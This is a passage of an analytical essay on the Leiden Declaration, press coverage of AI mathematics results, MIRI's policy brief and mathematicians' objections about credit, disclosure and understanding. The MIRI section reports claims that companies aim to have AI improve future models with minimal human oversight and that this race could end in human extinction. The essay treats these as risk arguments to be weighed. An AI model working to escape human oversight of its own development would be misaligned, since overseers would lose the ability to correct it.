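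On evaluation, the Leiden Declaration objects that companies publish on "market timelines", before the slower process of human review, and that publicity misleadingly uses particular mathematical tasks "as metrics for the general reasoning capacities" of commercial models. The first objection applies only mildly to OpenAI's May announcement, because nine experts had judged the proof before it came out, though they did so in about two weeks. The second applies more clearly, because OpenAI drew a conclusion about the "depth of reasoning" of its systems from one theorem.

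Portegies gave a reason to take that inference a little more seriously. Asked about the unit distance result by the Dutch newspaper NRC, he said that solving a mathematics problem was clever marketing, but that AI companies mainly want mathematics for training. As a model gets better at it, in Harris's translation, "its general reasoning skills also improve". A reader on Silicon Reckoner reported, as a mixture of speculation and gossip, that research aimed at competition mathematics had improved models' ability to write code. This is compatible with the Declaration, because practice at mathematics could improve a model generally even if a single theorem is a poor measure of the improvement. But if Portegies is right, governments can learn something about AI in other fields from a long run of mathematical successes.

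Of the drafters' worries, the one about autonomy is the hardest to test with a single result. OpenAI took the unit distance problem from a list that mathematicians made, so it followed their interests. The danger would come later, if universities and funders started to prefer questions on which AI makes quick progress.

### What "Don't believe the hype" asks for

The Leiden Declaration states that the technology industry currently has a strong commercial incentive to "overstate the capabilities" of its products. It advises policymakers to consult experts, including mathematicians, "rather than relying on press releases or popular reporting of mathematical results".

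The Leiden Declaration also calls on governments to regulate the AI industry more closely and to invest in public computing as an alternative to commercial systems. Its reasons include military uses, mass surveillance, misinformation and environmental harm. None of these concerns depends on AI being weak. Some are more serious if AI works well, since a model that reasons badly is a poor tool for surveillance.

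Several reports nevertheless turned the passage into a judgement on AI's abilities. AFP wrote that the signatories had warned governments not to "believe the hype" about AI systems' maths abilities. Tangermann, in *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to “Believe the Hype” About AI*, called it perhaps the strongest public rebuke yet and wrote that it was "throwing cold water on claims of a revolution in the field". Further down, he quoted the actual advice about press releases, which concerned where to get information. Mind Matters, a website sceptical of human-like AI, used the AFP story in an article arguing against the idea that AI is becoming human.

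Other journalists took the Declaration as a sign that AI was too good at mathematics. Harris lists *Science*, which called it a "public cry for help", and the Swedish newspaper Dagens ETC, which ran an article headed "Mathematical AI Panic" and suggested that the signatories might be nervous because AI had solved problems they couldn't. Within a fortnight, the press had presented the eleven-page Declaration as evidence both that AI couldn't really do mathematics and that it did mathematics alarmingly well, although the drafters had said neither.

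Harris strongly rejected the reports of panic. He said that outrage, disgust or indignation would better describe the feelings behind the text, at least for some of the drafters, and that calling it fearful insulted them and weakened its effect. He minded much less that several outlets had taken "Don't believe the hype" to mean that models might be less reliable than the industry claimed. If companies had been relying on mathematicians to vouch for their products, he wrote, the Declaration's most important effect might be to give investors one more reason to be nervous.

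Portegies also commented on AI's abilities. He told his university's magazine, Cursor, in *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*, that exaggeration "creates misplaced confidence in what AI is currently capable of". Reporters who read scepticism about AI into the declaration therefore had some basis for it, since a few of its authors held that view, though many of its signatories may not have.

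### An incentive without an example

The Leiden Declaration argues that companies are likely to exaggerate because they gain when people think highly of their products. Companies write the press releases, and popular reports often repeat them, so a government that relies on either is likely to get an exaggerated picture. The Declaration therefore advises governments to ask experts instead.

This supports the recommendation well enough, since a government doesn't need proof that a company has lied before seeking a second opinion. It doesn't show what that opinion will be, but the heading reads as if the answer were already known. A minister who remembers only the heading will conclude that AI is worse at mathematics than OpenAI says. Yet if the minister had followed the recommendation in May 2026, a mathematician who had read the proof would have said that the result was correct and important.

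The Leiden Declaration also gives no example of an overstated result. Weil's claim of October 2025, which presented a literature search as a discovery, would have been a good one. It would have shown policymakers what to look for and that a specialist such as Bloom could correct such a claim. The Declaration was presumably meant to outlast particular news stories, but without an example, readers can't tell whether companies exaggerate a little about a few results or wildly about most of them.

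The premise about motives is also disputed. In August a mathematician who works on AI at Google, whom Harris calls Tony, wrote on Silicon Reckoner that people wrongly imagine the laboratories want to "solve math" as a marketing gimmick. He admitted that he and his colleagues had at first been overexcited about their results, but said they had since shown considerable restraint. Harris answered that the experience of mathematicians inside the companies matters less than what executives tell investors. He pointed to an interview on the business channel CNBC in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the ten results of August and asked viewers to imagine "that level of capability applied to biology".

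Harris's argument is stronger where policymakers are concerned, because they are more likely to see the interview than to hear from the mathematicians. But Tony also gave a reason not to treat every announcement as an exaggeration. He was confident that OpenAI had solved many more than ten problems and had held back the rest on its mathematicians' advice. He gave no evidence, and nobody outside the company could check. Two months later OpenAI released papers on 372 problems. Some or all of those solutions may have come after August, but a government that had discounted the August press release would have been less prepared for October than one that had taken it at face value.

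The mathematician Shane Kelly describes harm that the commercial incentive can do and that the Declaration's short passage leaves out. In a footnote that Harris's readers discussed in August, he writes that AI companies are spreading misinformation about the goals of mathematical research, and that governments may respond by moving money from science to private interests. He also fears that talk of replaceable mathematicians will drive away early-career researchers, who are already on insecure contracts. On this account, governments should avoid misunderstanding what mathematics is for, as well as what AI can do. A ministry that thinks mathematics departments exist to settle open questions may close them even if it has an accurate idea of AI's abilities.

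### The advice after the autumn of 2026

In the autumn, the experts governments might have consulted were no longer telling them to discount AI's abilities. On 10 September, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called OpenAI's result a milestone in the history of mathematics. After the October release, Calegari (2026) wrote in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* that AI was "undeniably capable of making groundbreaking contributions across many areas of mathematics". He added that OpenAI's papers were atrociously written, broke the profession's rules on attribution and were in some cases wrong.

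In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026), the mathematician Ben Green notes that people often respond to warnings about AI by asking whether they are just hype from the companies. He says mathematicians can see independently and very clearly that everyone should be worried about the speed of development. Forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, made this point in a letter to its president on 16 September.

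Green's letter had a useful independence rule that people who had worked with the AI industry could not sign it. This excluded Tao, a corresponding Fellow who supported the letter. A government following the Declaration's advice could similarly ask experts with industry ties to explain the results but rely on others to judge them. As Tao's case shows, this would exclude some of the best-informed people from the judgement.

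Mathematicians are good judges of whether a theorem is true, new and important, but they have no special knowledge of whether a model that proves theorems can also break into a power station's computers or run a benefits office. Green's signatories drew on what they had seen in mathematics, which is real evidence of fast progress, but showing a danger to humanity requires other evidence as well. The drafters' phrase "experts, including mathematicians" reflects this limit, but few of the headlines did.

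Companies can also announce results faster than experts can assess them. In October, OpenAI removed three faulty manuscripts that it had already released. A government that waits for review will usually be some months behind, and results can change considerably in that time. GPT-6 Astra's result on Bloom's list rose from 3% in August to 17 solved problems out of 68 by late October.

Distrust of AI companies' claims matters more for some government decisions than for others. Suppose a ministry could spend £1 million to prevent an AI-assisted attack that would cost it £50 million. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of such an attack is above 2%. If officials think the chance is 60%, then halve it to 30% because they distrust the companies, they should still spend the money. Now suppose the same ministry is considering an AI system that will save it £10 million if it works as advertised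 and lose it £10 million if it doesn't. It should buy the system if the chance that it works is 60%, but not if the chance is 30%. Distrust of press releases is therefore much more useful to a government that is buying AI or cutting staff because of it than to one that is deciding whether to prepare for what AI might do.

The Leiden Declaration warns only against overestimating AI. That was understandable in June 2026, since most of the publicity had come from companies and a declaration about research does not have to cover national security. But underestimating AI is also a risk, and a heading that tells governments not to believe something makes it more likely.

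By September the leading complaint among mathematicians had changed. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* describes the medallists' declaration of 11 September, which objects to the "mass production" of AI-generated proofs and the damage it does to a human culture of understanding. This objection suggests that the signatories accept that AI can produce proofs. Tao, one of the signatories, wrote that week that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society". The medallists also opened the declaration to other signatories, as Tao (2026) noted when comparing it with the Leiden text, and within a week it had more than 7,000 signatures.

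### The same theorem as a warning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, wrote to policymakers about the unit distance result in May. MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) is a single page with a page of endnotes. Its argument is roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose model autonomously solved a famous problem, and prominent mathematicians verified the proof and consider it a breakthrough.
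2. The proof is part of a general trend. AI systems can now carry out long chains of new reasoning, and they are starting to outgrow the tests that people use to measure them.
3. These systems do best where people can easily verify the output, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for example, had turned up security flaws by the thousand in all the main operating systems and browsers.
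4. AI research also has many outputs that are easy to verify, and OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI to speed it up.
5. Both companies intend to use AI to improve future models with minimal human oversight, and they justify the hurry by the need to beat their rivals.
6. Many leading experts warn that this race ends in human extinction, and a growing number of political leaders want international restrictions.

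The first step relies heavily on OpenAI. MIRI attributes the description "general-purpose" to the company but states without attribution that the model worked autonomously. Its first three endnotes all lead to documents on OpenAI's website. One is the companion paper, so MIRI did consult experts, but it used their praise and left out their doubts, much as OpenAI had. It reports that Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals* but omits his relief at hearing it was a counterexample. MIRI also mentions that discrete geometry has applications in cryptography, wireless communication and medical imaging. The subject does, but the new arrangements beat a grid only when the number of points is far too large for any such use.

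The middle of MIRI's argument is better than OpenAI's own argument. OpenAI generalised from mathematics to biology and medicine, where a model's suggestions can take years to test. MIRI accepts that AI does best where answers are easy to check, which is most of Newport's case against generalising. It then names two other fields that matter to governments and where answers are also easy to check. The link with cybersecurity has some support. A mathematician who signs himself Grigori recalled on Silicon Reckoner that Geordie Williamson, in a talk at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, had compared finding a counterexample to finding an exploit. The comparison fits the Jacobian counterexample, which anyone can check quickly, better than the unit distance one, which needed a general proof.

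AI research is only partly like this. A researcher can see immediately whether a program runs or a test score rises, but a large training run is expensive and may take months to show whether an idea was good. It is harder still to verify whether a new model is safe, which is the question that matters to MIRI. If AI speeds up the measurable part of the work and leaves the rest to people, AI's abilities could advance faster than its safety. MIRI's brief would have been stronger if it had made this point.

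MIRI supports the last step with a statement on extinction risk that many AI researchers signed in 2023, not with the unit distance proof. The proof gives someone who rejects that statement no reason to accept the last step. It does support a smaller claim, that AI was advancing quickly in at least one difficult field, and MIRI was right about that. An official who read MIRI's page in May would have been less surprised by the next six months than one who read Tangermann's article in June.

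MIRI has no shares to sell, but frightening news helps its cause, so the drafters' advice to consult experts is as sensible for readers of MIRI's brief as for readers of OpenAI's press release. Despite their difference in tone, the Leiden Declaration and MIRI's brief both ask governments to control the AI industry more tightly. MIRI and the drafters would probably disagree about the public computing that the drafters want, since MIRI is trying to slow down the most powerful systems, whoever owns them.

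### Objections from mathematicians

In *The Leiden Declaration*, David Bachman, a professor of mathematics, data science and computer science, agrees with much of the declaration itself, including its account of why attribution matters. A mathematician may spend years on one theorem, and the only direct reward is a line on a CV. Promotion, grants and invitations come later and depend on other people citing the work. Bachman thinks AI developers absolutely must deal with missing citations. His main objection is that the declaration's recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values.

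Bachman's best example is credit. By custom, a paper cites the results it uses directly, but not the results those relied on. If an AI theorem relies on a person's theorem, and a later theorem relies directly only on the AI one, the later paper need not mention that person. Bachman expects AI-generated proofs to multiply faster than human ones, so people will get less credit for their work even if every AI paper follows the citation rules. He sees nothing in the recommendations that would prevent this. He also suggests that mathematicians may have to accept it, because proven truths belong to humanity and using them to find more is progress.

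Bachman is right that better citation won't stop the dilution. It is less clear that this makes credit a part of culture rather than a value. Citations reward people, but readers also use them to find out where an idea came from and to learn more about it, which remains useful when nobody's promotion depends on it. Bachman needs a test for telling a value from a custom, and he doesn't give one. The Leiden Declaration counts attribution among its values from the start.

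The disagreement is sharper over speed. The drafters ask readers to consider whether preserving these values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". Bachman replies that progress itself, and not just its pace, may be at stake. He imagines that the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis is ten billion lines long. A machine could find and check it, but a person reading one line per second without a break would need about 317 years. He complains that the Declaration does not address whether mathematicians should reject such a proof or, if not, what they should do with it.

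Five months later, mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at the same speed would take a little over six months. Alpöge could explain the plan behind it, so it isn't the unreadable proof Bachman had in mind, but it is close enough to show that his question was practical. The drafters partly answer it. Their first value combines certainty and understanding, and a proof that only a machine can follow provides certainty without understanding. They would presumably accept the theorem as true but regard the mathematics as unfinished. Dahlgren similarly says that a correct proof which only AIs understand is "of limited value".

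Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks that people's idea of understanding will change. He was answering the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), but his point applies equally to the Leiden text. He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. He says it may take many people to interpret what an AI produces, and that this is not necessarily a fault. His example is a good one, but hundreds of people each understood part of the classification because they had written it, whereas people who receive a finished proof from outside have to start from nothing.

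Bachman also finds it odd that the drafters list the dangers of AI to society without mentioning wider benefits. They name warfare, oppression and mass surveillance as uses of commercial models. He points out that Anthropic was in conflict with the US Defense Department because it did not want its model used for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. This is a fair criticism of the document's balance, but it does little to weaken the recommendation for more public oversight, since a public that approves of Anthropic's refusal might still prefer not to rely on companies to refuse.

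A more practical objection concerns disclosure. The drafters want mathematicians to state carefully how they have used AI, but they also raise serious ethical doubts about using it. Grigori, who has served on a postdoctoral hiring committee, fears that committees will hold honest disclosures against applicants, and the Declaration contains no promise that they won't. He gives the example of a student whose supervisor tries out ideas on a chatbot before giving advice. The student may never know, and if she thanks a supervisor who is known to use AI, readers may value her work less. He expects a "don't ask, don't tell" arrangement to follow. Kelly, for a different reason, did not want to advertise the computer model he had used in preparing a paper, so he disclosed that he had used one but gives its name and the company's only on request.

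Grigori's fear seems justified, and journals and universities could reduce it by stating in advance which uses of AI are acceptable. Without such rules, students and others without permanent jobs, whom the drafters especially want to protect, have the most to lose from disclosure.

Dahlgren notices a similar problem with press releases. She thinks companies announce results in blog posts partly because the usual channels for publishing mathematics can't handle AI-generated work. The drafters want results to be peer reviewed and authors to be human. A company whose model has produced a proof by itself must therefore find people willing to be named as authors or publish the proof on its own website. That doesn't excuse misleading announcements, but some announcements would appear on company websites even if companies didn't want publicity.

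Calegari shares the drafters' annoyance with AI companies but disagrees about where to direct the effort. He says that mathematicians have much more control over how they hire, publish and teach than over "the behavior of trillion-dollar companies". Many of the Leiden recommendations do concern hiring, publishing and funding. Those addressed to industry had had no obvious effect by the autumn, and the medallists repeated several of the complaints in September.

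Some people suspect that the declaration is an attempt by mathematicians to protect their jobs. When Siobhan Roberts of the New York Times put this to the drafters, Ochigame replied that no technology will make mathematics obsolete, because nobody can automate the shared effort to understand intricate ideas. Ochigame worried instead that a handful of corporations would impose "an impoverished view of mathematics" and destroy the institutions that support it. According to the University of Edinburgh's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, research has taught Michael Barany, a historian of science and another drafter, that conversations about values and institutions can affect mathematics as much as conversations about theories do.

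Grigori was not satisfied with social reasons of this kind. He compared slowing AI down for the sake of the community to wishing that Grigori Perelman had never proved the Poincaré conjecture, so that many people could have kept working on it for decades. He said outsiders and funding agencies will want a mathematical reason to preserve the community. Harris called his view of the community's purpose "brutally reductive" and replied that mathematics has no single reason to exist, any more than humanity does.

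That reply may satisfy mathematicians, but a finance ministry is likely to ask Grigori's question again. The Declaration gives a better answer than Harris did. It says that people need mathematicians' expert knowledge to use mathematics effectively and to come up with new and significant questions. A government could accept that without caring about the community for its own sake. But the government would have to keep checking that the claim was still true, because the argument gets weaker if AI systems learn to choose good questions as well as they answer them.
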